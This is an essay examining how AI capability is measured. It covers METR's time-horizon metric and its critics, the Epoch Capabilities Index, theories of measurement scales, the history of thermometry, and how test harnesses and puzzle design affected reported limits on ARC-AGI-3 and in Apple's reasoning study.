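The exponential trend continued on tasks whose results a program can check, partly because of how developers train models. They use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works well for code and mathematics, where a program can check whether a solution is correct, but less well for tasks like choosing a research direction, where people may not know for months whether the choice was good.

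The models did worse on the judgement tasks. In one, they designed new AI evaluations, and METR researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. It also reports that METR now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

These two statements are hard to reconcile if the bar was usefulness. Newsroom America does not say what the bar was, but it was more likely a minimum level of competence, and a design has to be much better than that before a researcher would want to use it. If so, the models improved noticeably in a year but still produced no design that METR wanted to use. The lack of useful designs would then not be evidence that progress had stalled, nor would a model's clearing the bar be evidence that AI can take over the design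 of evaluations.

In the other judgement task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. The standard for these scores has to come from people, who often disagree about philosophy. When a model's scores differ from theirs, the model may be reasoning badly or may have found something they missed. For present models, bad reasoning is the more plausible explanation in most cases, but evaluators can't tell which is right from the task alone. This will matter more as models improve.

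These tasks widen what METR measures but don't restore the old precision. People have to judge a proposed evaluation by reading it, and their standards may shift from one year to the next, whereas a two-day programming task has a length and a pass mark. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, whose work on open-world evaluations was discussed earlier, welcomed the move towards more creative tests and was not surprised that models did worse on them.

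### Unrealistic tasks and a small sample of people

Nathan Witkin had attacked the measure for this concentration on checkable work in *Against the METR graph*. Witkin argues that the tasks are contrived, and METR's own paper lists the ways in which they differ from real jobs. A program has to be able to score them, which rules out most questions of value. No other agents take part, so the model never has to coordinate or compete. Few tasks require careful use of a scarce resource or carry a severe penalty for a mistake. Witkin concludes that the measure provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of knowledge workers.

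He has a strong case about the level of the horizon. OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on tasks from its own employees than on METR's original suite. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the 80% horizon on real tasks inside OpenAI at about 16 minutes, compared with four hours for Claude Mythos Preview on METR's tasks. But "almost nothing" goes too far, because success on OpenAI's internal tasks has also been rising. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports an increase from 23% in March to 46% in October on research tasks of two to four hours. A measure can be far off on how much a model can do at work and still correctly show that the amount is growing. METR's new open-ended tasks address only part of the complaint, since any task that METR can give to many models under equal conditions will be tidier than a job.

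Witkin also charges that the human times come from a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. The times do depend on who does the tasks. Naam notes that METR's task lengths reflect a generally skilled programmer, and that a specialist in the task's field could often finish much sooner, perhaps in a tenth of the time. The same model would have a far shorter horizon if specialists had set the times.

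Errors in the human times affect the horizons much more than the doubling time. If every human time is too long by a factor k, every horizon is too long by the same k, and the doubling time doesn't change. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) tested this with METR's data by letting the human times vary within their likely errors. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. For the horizons, an error common to all the human times, and as large as the usual difference between one person and another, would cause a shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Taking account of people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, because a task that some experts fail is effectively longer than the successful experts' times suggest.

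METR may have assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, a bias this check would not detect. In that case k is not constant, and the recorded times for the long tasks are shorter than they would have been for the people who did the short ones. Suppose a 16-hour task would have taken those people 32 hours, while the times for one-hour tasks are right. Models that went from one hour to 16 would then really have gone from one to 32. That is five doublings instead of four, so a doubling time of 4 months would become 3.2. Witkin's criticism is usually taken as a reason to think that METR overstates progress, but this bias would make METR understate it. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data that would show whether the bias exists. The analysis is a single forum post, and AI wrote almost all of its code, so others need to check it.

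### The 50% bar

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about language models, objects to the measure's 50% success threshold. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he writes that the central problem with generative AI is reliability, which a graph with such a low threshold doesn't measure. He also denies that Mythos Preview broke the measure, and points out that the existing tasks leave plenty of room at thresholds of 80% or 95%.

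The 80% horizon of four hours is well within the range where METR has tasks, so the suite could keep measuring it for some time after it could no longer measure the 50% horizon. METR publishes both. But the further the success rate is above 50%, the more the horizon depends on the assumed shape of the curve. The values for Claude Opus 4.5 would put its 99% horizon at about seven seconds, which is a product of the formula and not a credible description of the model.

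Measuring 99% reliability directly would be hard for a different reason. To show at 95% confidence that a model succeeds at least 99% of the time, an evaluator needs about 300 independent successes with no failures, all on tasks of roughly the same length. That is more tasks than METR has at all lengths combined. Even a perfect model would fail the test if 2% of the tasks were faulty. Marcus's complaint that nobody has data at 95% or 99% is fair, but the data would be missing whether or not the model was reliable.

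The right success rate to require also depends on the use. An airline that wants to replace a maintenance planner needs a rate far above 80%. Someone looking for a flaw in a computer system can try again, and a model with a 50% success rate has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. For that purpose, 50% is a demanding standard if the user can recognise a success.

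Marcus adds that the graph covers software, not general intelligence, and that a real engineer may oversee projects lasting months or years. METR's suite can't measure performance on projects that long because its longest tasks take days, and the formula doesn't guarantee that the same curve holds for work that takes a year.

### Is an hour always the same distance?

The formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. William Fithian tested that assumption. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons from the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. In place of the straight line between the logarithm of human time and difficulty, he used a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces:

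P(success) = σ(a(θ − f(log t)))

This is a simplified form, with θ and a defined as in item response theory. The spline f converts human time into difficulty for AI. If METR's assumption were exactly right, f would be a straight line.

Fithian's curve for converting human task time into difficulty for AI is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. A task that takes a person half an hour is therefore not much harder for AI than one that takes two minutes. Fithian notes that going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. His version also predicted success better than METR's when he fitted it to part of the data and tested it on the rest. He recommends that readers look at the conversion curve alongside any time horizon, especially as task suites grow to include longer tasks.

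By Lee's figures, GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes in March 2023, and OpenAI's o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024. Nearly all of that tenfold rise lay in the flat stretch, so it required less improvement than the graph suggests. The later rise, from 40 minutes for o1 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, can't be explained in the same way, because all of it lay where the conversion is close to straight. It took 14 months, which is a doubling every three and a half months. Even at the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6, 5 hours, the doubling time is under five months.

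The flat stretch shows that equal steps in time horizon need not be equal steps in ability. It also makes the shortage of long tasks more worrying. Fithian could find the irregularity between 2 and 30 minutes because METR has many tasks of that length. METR has only five tasks above 16 hours, so another flat stretch, or a steep one, could lie just beyond the end of the suite and nobody could detect it.

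## Is there a scale of capability that does not depend on human performance?

METR measures difficulty in human working time, so any irregularity in how long people take also distorts its scale for AI. A scale without this weakness would have to base its units on something other than human working time. How good those units need to be depends on the claims people want to make with them.

### Order, steps and ratios

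*On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), by the psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens, sorts scales by the claims they support. An ordinal scale gives only an order, like the finishing positions in a race. On an interval scale, equal differences in number represent equal differences in the thing measured. The step from 10°C to 20°C is as large as the step from 20°C to 30°C, and the two steps remain equal in Fahrenheit, which has a different zero and unit. A ratio scale also has a true zero, as length does, so 20 metres is twice 10 metres. Celsius has no true zero, so 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, and in Fahrenheit the same two temperatures are 68 and 50.

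"Twice as capable" therefore needs a ratio scale, and "accelerating" needs at least an interval scale. The table shows three ways to score the same three hypothetical models, released a year apart.

| Scale | First model | Second model | Third model | Progress appears to be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2 | 4 | 8 | speeding up |
| log₂ x | 1 | 2 | 3 | steady |
| 10 − 8/x | 6 | 8 | 9 | slowing down |

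All three scales put the models in the same order, so the order alone gives no reason to prefer one scale over another. But three equally capable models would tie on every scale, so an ordinal scale is enough to show that progress has stopped, though not that it has slowed.

A benchmark score is a ratio-scale measure of the share of tasks a model solved, but not of the model's ability, because the share depends on which tasks the designer chose. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* gives the example of a model that suddenly solves 60 more of FrontierMath's 300 problems. The model may have become much better at mathematics, or it may have picked up one skill that let it solve 60 similar problems.

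### How the Epoch Capabilities Index gets its steps

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) links easy benchmarks to hard ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe how it applies the item response formula to whole benchmarks instead of single tasks:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. A program looks for the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores at once.

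Suppose α is 1 for two benchmarks. On the easy one, model X scores 50% and model Y scores 88%, which puts Y 2 units above X. On the hard one, Y scores 12% and model Z scores 50%, which puts Z 2 units above Y. Z is then 4 units above X, although X and Z were never tested on the same benchmark. The index depends heavily on such indirect comparisons because Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations.

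This calculation uses no human test results, although people wrote most of the tests. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, since Epoch AI sets them by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. The scale has no maximum. Test scores help show what a value means. In the data behind Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, GPT-4 has a value of about 126. It scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 1% on practice problems for a mathematics competition. GPT-5 scored 87% on the competition problems and 25% on the first three tiers of FrontierMath.

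The size of each step on the scale depends on the assumed curve. On the S-shaped curve above, going from 50% to 88% counts as the same gain in capability as going from 88% to 98%. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, on which the first gain is nearly four times as large as the second. The data aren't enough to determine which curve is right. On held-out scores, the S-curve explained 86.4% of the variation and the straight line 86.8%.

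Switching curves changes the broad trend much less than this example suggests, because a model near the ceiling of one benchmark is usually in the middle range of another. The assumption that every benchmark has a curve of the same shape matters more. Let g be any increasing function, and relabel every model's capability as C′ = g(C). The formula

score = σ(α(g⁻¹(C′) − D))

then predicts exactly the same scores as before. If g is the exponential function, steady progress in C becomes explosive progress in C′. The reason to prefer C is that the curves of all the benchmarks then have one simple shape. That is convenient, but nobody has shown that scores on geography puzzles and on programming tasks really do respond to general capability in the same way.

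School testing has the same problem when researchers link tests for different year groups to measure how much children learn. *Vertical Scaling and Growth Using mirt* compares item response theory with an older method by the psychologist Louis Thurstone, which divides the growth between two year groups by roughly √(1 + 2.9s²), where s is the spread of ability within a group. One unit of growth on the item response scale becomes 0.51 on Thurstone's if the spread is 1, and 0.36 if it is 1.5. If older children vary more than younger ones, learning that is steady on the item response scale therefore slows down on Thurstone's.

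Evaluators can get a true interval scale from test results with the Rasch model, which the Stanford AIMS Lab describes. This version of item response theory gives every task the same slope, so one AI model's lead over another is the same on every task when measured in log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures). But evaluators would have to discard every task with a different slope, and the scale would measure only success on the remaining tasks. Equal steps on that scale might not be equal steps in programming ability, for example.

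### Elo ratings

Games provide a unit without any human reference, because programs can play each other. The physicist Arpad Elo devised the usual rating system for chess. If A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A lead of 100 Elo points gives a player a 64% chance of winning, and a lead of 400 points gives odds of ten to one. A rating R can also be converted into a strength, s = 10^(R/400). Doubling a player's strength doubles its odds against every opponent, and a player of strength zero always loses, so strength is a ratio scale, though only of the odds of winning.

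Those odds may not reflect how much better one player is. A sprinter who ran 100 metres in exactly 10 seconds every time would win every race against one who always took 10.1 seconds. No finite difference in Elo corresponds to a guaranteed win, yet their speeds differ by only 1%. In chess, the best programs nearly always draw with each other from the normal starting position, so organisers of computer tournaments start them from unbalanced positions to get more decisive games. This changes the gaps between ratings without changing the programs.

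A reader of *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* suggested treating every benchmark as a set of contests between models. Evaluators would no longer need to assume a curve for scores, but they would lose information about how much one model outscored another. A model's rating would still mean only that it tends to beat the other models on existing tests.

### Lewis's case against every current measure

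Gregory Lewis argued in August 2026 that no current measure gives an interval scale of AI capability. In his account, a score is linked to what the test measured, such as success at exam questions, which is in turn linked to what people care about, such as ability at mathematics. Even imprecise links usually preserve order, so someone who beats a classmate on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics. But equal steps in score would be equal steps in ability only if both links were almost as exact as a law of nature.

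Lewis applies this to prediction error, which researchers can measure without human test-takers by checking how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. He compares it to reaction time in people. Faster people score slightly higher on intelligence tests, but nobody thinks someone who reacts twice as fast is twice as intelligent.

The time horizon has a true zero and a familiar unit, which seem to make it a better scale, but its minutes may not be equal steps in capability. Lewis's figures are 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, a little below METR's January value, and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. If every minute were an equal step, the 426-minute gain between these two versions would exceed all the progress in AI up to and including Opus 4.5, which Lewis considers absurd.

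The natural reply to Lewis is to put the horizon on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling is one step. Opus 4.6 is then 1.3 steps ahead of Opus 4.5, which is about 6 steps ahead of GPT-4. People choose the logarithm because it makes the gaps much more believable, and METR's measurements don't require it, so anyone who gives this reply concedes most of Lewis's point.

Lewis also suspects that the time horizon grows exponentially mostly because the time people need rises steeply with task difficulty. An adult can recall an answer from the multiplication table in a second but might need weeks with the textbooks to answer one graduate mathematics exam question. On METR's tasks, each extra 6 percentage points in the share of tasks solved corresponds to roughly one doubling of the horizon, so a steady rise in that share produces exponential growth in the horizon. The measure can still be useful,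 since an employer who pays by the hour may care more about human time than about any underlying ability. Lewis notes, however, that the horizon has so far been a poor guide to how much AI speeds up real programming.

### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Two measures show an acceleration in 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the ECI rose about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. It also reports a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon from October 2024. Around the same time, developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

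Lewis suggests that a change of tests could have produced both accelerations. About a quarter of METR's tasks are single short actions, and most of the others are much longer. Suppose a long task needs 20 steps, all of which must succeed. A model that improves from 90% to 95% on each step gains 5 percentage points on the single actions but 24 on the long task, from 12% to 36%. So once models have mastered the short tasks and started to succeed at the long ones, the same rate of improvement makes their scores rise faster. METR's method fits one curve to both kinds of task, which can make this look like an acceleration.

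The ECI may have a similar join around 2024, when many new benchmarks appeared. Most of them test mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are best at. As these benchmarks make up more of the index, the "general capability" it measures shifts towards the strengths of the newest models. Lewis found that benchmarks from 2024 onwards had slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as those of older ones.

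Lewis admits that the steeper slopes are weak evidence for this. The ECI estimates a separate slope for each benchmark, so if its assumptions hold, it has already corrected for the difference. When a reader asked how to test the idea, Lewis guessed that the acceleration would be only slightly weaker if Epoch scored each model using just the benchmarks that predate it. That is a large concession, though he would not take such a result as proof that the acceleration was real.

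Epoch AI argues that the scale is linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150. It grants that other things people care about may not rise in step with the index, but holds that a change in the index's slope does mean faster or slower progress. Recent GPT models fit this view poorly. On the raw scale of Ho and colleagues, GPT-4 scored 0.6 units above GPT-3, and GPT-5 scored 1.0 above GPT-4, yet many people found the second jump less impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the change less noticeable, or that the early data are too sparse. Lewis offers the simpler explanation that nothing in the method ties the size of a step to how impressive it is.

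Epoch's better argument is that its index predicts other results well. Ho and colleagues found that the index accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizon. The median for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data to compare was 62%. Two groups using different tasks and methods therefore produced scales that are almost linearly related, once METR's is in logarithms. Lewis can answer that both scales share a distortion, but their agreement at least rules out each being arbitrary in its own way.

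Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for the acceleration in four measures. It appeared in three of them: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics problems. Two straight lines described the trend best, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to write working code for an unusual machine learning problem, with no outside tools. Epoch suspects that developers have not trained their models for such conditions, and notes that WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. But WeirdML is also a single benchmark that does not join old tests to new ones, so Lewis's explanation also predicts its steady trend.

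The acceleration is probably real for mathematics and programming, because developers changed how they trained models at about that time and aimed the change at these subjects. Its size is much less certain. Ho and colleagues measured a 1.95-fold speed-up in the historical data, but in simulated data without any acceleration, their method falsely detected one 38% of the time on average.

### Scales built without human norms

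Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure that makes no reference to people in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They score an agent by how much reward it would collect across every environment that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, the sum runs over all environments μ, and V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect in μ, between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Every extra bit halves an environment's weight. An agent that gets a perfect score in one 3-bit environment and fails everywhere else scores 1/8 overall, while an agent that gets perfect scores only in two environments, of 5 and 10 bits, scores about 1/31.

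Nobody can compute this number, because the sum has infinitely many terms and K is uncomputable. To be sure that a program is the shortest one for an environment, we would have to know what every shorter program does, and no general method can tell which of those programs will ever finish. Legg and Joel Veness later estimated the measure by running simple agents on randomly generated short programs. This gives a usable test, but its environments are very simple.

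The other difficulty is that the length of a program depends on the language, or formally on the reference machine that runs it. Any general-purpose machine can imitate any other with a translation program of fixed length, so the values of K on two machines never differ by more than a constant. But an environment's weight is 2^-K, so a translation program of 100 bits can change that weight by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that an agent that is optimal under one reference machine can score close to the minimum under another. The measure avoids human norms, but its scores depend on the choice of machine, which can even reverse the order of two agents.

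François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, rejected the idea of measuring intelligence by skill at all in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). A developer can buy skill at almost any task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Simplified, his formula is an average over many tasks of

difficulty of generalising / (built-in knowledge + experience)

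Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same level in a new board game, one after a thousand practice games and the other after ten million. The first is far more intelligent by this definition. Chollet measures all three terms by the length of programs, so his exact formula is as uncomputable as Legg and Hutter's. He deliberately keeps the human reference, arguing that a system can be intelligent only over some range of tasks and that the range worth measuring is the human one. ARC therefore assumes only knowledge that people have from early childhood, such as counting and the idea that objects persist.

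Chollet's definition measures how efficiently a system gains capability, but most people who ask about AI want to know how much capability it has. A model trained on most of the internet may be very inefficient at learning and still be able to break into a bank's computers.

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Lexin Zhou, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues measure a system's ability by the demands of the tasks it can do. They wrote 18 rubrics, each describing levels of one demand, such as logical reasoning, attention or knowledge of the natural sciences. A language model used the rubrics to rate about 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks. A system's ability on each scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time.

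A task's level on these scales doesn't depend on which AI systems have attempted it, so a question that needs level 4 reasoning today will still need it next year. On the ECI, adding a new model can shift the values of all the others. The demand levels also predicted whether a model would answer a particular question correctly, including on benchmarks the researchers had held back. But the rubrics still depend on human norms, since people wrote the descriptions and the levels of knowledge refer to stages of human education. The levels also may not be evenly spaced. The top level is open-ended, so once a model succeeds at most tasks there, someone has to work out what a higher level would demand.

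We can measure the size of a factoring problem in digits and the size of a logic puzzle in steps. Both are ratio scales that do not depend on human performance, but there is no way to convert digits into steps.

### How temperature got its scale

Physicists once had the same difficulties measuring temperature, as the philosopher Hasok Chang recounts in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). Early thermometers relied on the expansion of a liquid, and different liquids gave different readings. Suppose three thermometers, filled with mercury, alcohol and water, all read 0 in freezing water and 100 in boiling water. In a bath where the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads about 44 and the water one about 26. To find out which liquid expands evenly, physicists needed to know the true temperature, and that required a thermometer they already trusted.

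In the 1840s, Victor Regnault made progress by testing only whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass gave different readings at high temperatures. Air thermometers agreed well, even when Regnault filled them to different densities, so he preferred them without claiming to know that air expanded evenly.

Ho and colleagues made a comparable check on the ECI. They fitted it once with benchmarks that large developers report results on and once with benchmarks that developers ignore. On average, the two versions differed by 0.12 raw units, or two to three months of progress. When they dropped benchmarks at random, the estimated pace of progress ranged from 0.43 to 0.64 units a year. The index roughly passes Regnault's test, but with less precision than he demanded of a thermometer.

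Mercury thermometers also stop working below about −39°C, where mercury freezes and contracts sharply. Travellers in Siberia in the 1730s therefore recorded temperatures that were far too low. Investigators could not find this error using mercury alone, so they had to compare it with instruments that worked in other ways. In the 1830s Claude Pouillet showed that air, alcohol and electrical thermometers agreed closely down to about −80°C. Instruments based on such different physical effects would be unlikely to agree so closely if they were all wrong.

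Mercury thermometers fail at high temperatures because mercury boils and glass softens. The potter Josiah Wedgwood instead measured the heat of his kilns by how much small pieces of clay shrank. He used the expansion of silver to link this scale to Fahrenheit's over a short range, then extrapolated linearly. His scale put the melting point of silver at about 4,700°F, but the true value is about 1,760°F. The size of his error became clear only after others had measured high temperatures with platinum, melting ice and air. The ECI also joins its scales over short ranges of overlap, and no independent instrument covers its upper end.

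Thermodynamics then supplied what the comparisons could not. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, defined temperature through an ideal engine that takes in heat Q₁ from a hot body and gives off heat Q₂ to a cold one:

T₁ / T₂ = Q₁ / Q₂

If an ideal engine takes in 400 joules of heat from a hot body and gives off 300 to a cold one, the hot body's temperature is 4/3 of the cold body's, whatever the engine contains. This gave temperature a true zero and made ratios meaningful. Nobody can build an ideal engine, so Thomson and James Joule measured how far real gases depart from ideal behaviour and used the results to correct the air thermometer. The corrections were small because decades of comparison had already made the air thermometer a good instrument.

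### Does intelligence have such a theory to wait for?

Lewis thinks that AI may be at the stage of the early thermometers, and he mentions the regular relation between computing power and prediction error as a possible starting point for a scale. But one number is enough for temperature because two bodies that are each in thermal equilibrium with a third are also in equilibrium with each other, and ability shows no such pattern. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their index values predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that asks where a photograph was taken. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* rebuilds the index with four dimensions, including scientific knowledge and acting as an agent. If the dimensions are real, two models may have no overall order until someone decides how much each dimension counts.

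Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence is the nearest thing to a theory that measures capability with a single number. However, it leaves open the choice of reference machine, and that choice can change which of two agents is more intelligent. The only arbitrary choice in Thomson's definition of temperature is the size of the degree, which can never change which of two bodies is hotter.

The psychologist Joel Michell has argued since the 1990s that psychologists assume, without testing it, that traits such as intelligence are quantities. Some things have an order but no amounts. For example, one argument may be clearer than another without being clearer by any number of units. Michell also finds it suspicious that item response theory gets its units from error. If every model solved all the tasks below its level and none above it, which sounds like perfect measurement, the results would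 give only an order. A defender can answer that a 70% success rate carries information that a pass alone does not. But testers can choose how much randomness a language model uses when it picks its words, so part of the error that sets the unit depends on their choice.

Whether a trait is a quantity is testable in principle. Write p(i, j) for the success rate of model i on tasks of type j. If success depends only on the sum of the model's ability and the ease of the task, then the following must hold:

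If p(2, 1) ≥ p(1, 2) and p(3, 2) ≥ p(2, 3), then p(3, 1) ≥ p(1, 3).

To see why, let a be ability and e be ease. The two conditions are then a₂ + e₁ ≥ a₁ + e₂ and a₃ + e₂ ≥ a₂ + e₃. Adding them and cancelling a₂ and e₂ leaves a₃ + e₁ ≥ a₁ + e₃. The test uses only the order of the success rates, so it doesn't assume the interval scale it is meant to establish. It is hard to run on people, who get tired and remember the questions, but evaluators can give a language model the same task a thousand times and reset it after each attempt. If the rule failed by more than chance would explain, these abilities and tasks would not fit on a single additive scale. If it held across many models and task types, evaluators would have some evidence of an interval scale for those tasks and could then check whether the scale extends to harder ones.

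## How often has an apparent limit come from the test or from how the model was run?

Even a perfect scale of capability could record only what a model did on certain tasks, with certain software and a certain budget. Models have often done far better once someone changed one of these conditions, and many people infer that the limits of today's models may vanish in the same way. Step by step, the argument is:

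1. Researchers have often reported that an AI system could not get beyond some level of performance.
2. In many of those cases, the same system got well beyond it when someone changed the test, the harness or the metric (the rule that turns answers into a score).
3. The evidence for the limits that people report today is of the same kind.
4. So today's limits may also come from the test, the harness or the metric.

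It is hard to deny that an apparent limit may come from the test or from how the model was run. To say that it probably does, we would need to know what share of reported limits turned out to have that cause, and nobody seems to have counted. The evidence also has to come from cases in which the same system did better when tested or run differently, because when a newer model succeeds where an older one failed, the older model's limit may have been real.

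### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so players have to work out both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the games. A model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with the people who completed the same level. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that the model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

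The harnesses differ in how much of the model's thinking they keep between turns. The Standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning from before each action. When a conversation grows too long, the adapter replaces the older part with a summary, a technique called compaction.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to interpret the game from scratch each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters, so the model gradually lost track of what it had tried. Keeping the reasoning and compacting older messages instead of dropping them raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth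 of the output tokens.

ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Raising the effort from low to maximum more than tripled the score in the Standard harness but made almost no difference in the Provider Adapter. An evaluator who had only the Standard harness would conclude that Astra needs long thought for these games, when it mostly lacked memory. Surprisingly, the model did better in the Standard harness with no private reasoning than with a little, possibly because it then puts more of its thinking into its notes, which the harness keeps.

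ARC Prize treats Astra's 62.7% on the Standard harness as the figure to compare with other models, because that harness gives every model the same minimal interface. The foundation also believes that an artificial general intelligence, which it defines as a system that can acquire any human skill as efficiently as a human, should be able to manage with its own notes. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the Standard harness, but many news reports compared that score with Astra's 99.9%, which came from a different harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that its own coverage did so too.

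The same interface can still handicap some models more than others. OpenAI trains its models to rely on retained reasoning, so they probably lose more without it than a model that usually writes its thoughts down. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the complaint that rival developers have no access to the Provider Adapter. But anyone who pays for OpenAI's models can switch on the same features, so the 99.9% reflects performance that customers can get. It is the better estimate of Astra's capability, while 62.7% is better for ranking Astra against other companies' models.

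Nearly all of the 37 points Astra missed therefore came from the harness. The harness doesn't explain the rise from one model to the next, because all three ran in the same Standard harness, where GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8% and Astra 62.7%. Even with its memory restored, Sol scored only 38.3% on the public games, where it had scored higher than on the private ones. Sol's low score came partly from the harness and partly from a real limit, which Astra then passed.

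Other harnesses have produced gains just as large. According to The Next Web, Nvidia built one with which Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% to clearing every level. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness that let it write and run code. For a maze game, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict patrols' movements. ARC Prize counts this as the combined performance of a model and its tools, since the human players had no such help. More computing time has had smaller effects elsewhere. AISI's larger budgets helped somewhat with programming but not with HealthBench.

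### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported a limit in reasoning models that they took to be real. *The Illusion of Thinking* tested the models on four puzzles that could be made larger without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A tower of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involved swapping rows of checkers and restacking blocks. A simulator checked every move, and each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt.

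As the puzzles grew, accuracy declined and then dropped to almost zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, the drop came at seven or eight disks. Near that point the models also began to reason less, although they had plenty of tokens left. They failed at about the same size even when the prompt contained the full algorithm. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches might be running into fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

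*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment largely written by Claude Opus, blamed the experiment. River Crossing has no solution for more than five pairs if the boat holds three people, yet Apple had marked models as failing on such puzzles. Lawsen also argued that the list of moves for a tall tower takes too many tokens. An earlier version of the comment assumed that models write out the whole list again at every step, which put the limit at six or seven disks, close to where the collapse occurred. Readers pointed out that models don't do this. At about 10 tokens per move, a single list for n disks takes about 10 × (2ⁿ − 1) tokens, so 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks, and 8 disks need only about 2,550.

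Lawsen conceded that the collapse came well before the token limit and proposed that the models were choosing to stop. In someone else's replication, one model had written "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". When Lawsen asked several models for a program that prints the moves for 15 disks, nearly all the attempts succeeded. But Lawsen ran too few trials for reliable statistics, and the program is in many textbooks, so writing it may need little more than recall.

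Shojaee and colleagues removed the unsolvable puzzles and the towers above 12 disks from a revised version and kept their conclusion. They found that with 8 disks, the first wrong move typically came after about 40 of the 255 moves. A model that stops early to save space would leave a short list of correct moves, but these lists contained mistakes. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes a much smaller model that had to solve a tower of 7 disks in 127 moves. On move 23 it put disk 5 on top of disk 3. It continued making illegal moves for a while, and on move 63 its output stated that all the disks had reached the target peg.

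Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the experiments with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. To avoid requiring one long answer, they asked for only a few moves at a time, continuing from the position reached. The model still failed at around 8 disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse, often moving disks back and forth endlessly.

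Gemini did much better on solvable River Crossing puzzles, even with 100 pairs and a boat for four people. That puzzle is easier than its size suggests, because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others across one pair at a time. Gemini had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. The models Apple tested had failed with three pairs, which gave Gemini little difficulty, so part of the original result was specific to those models.

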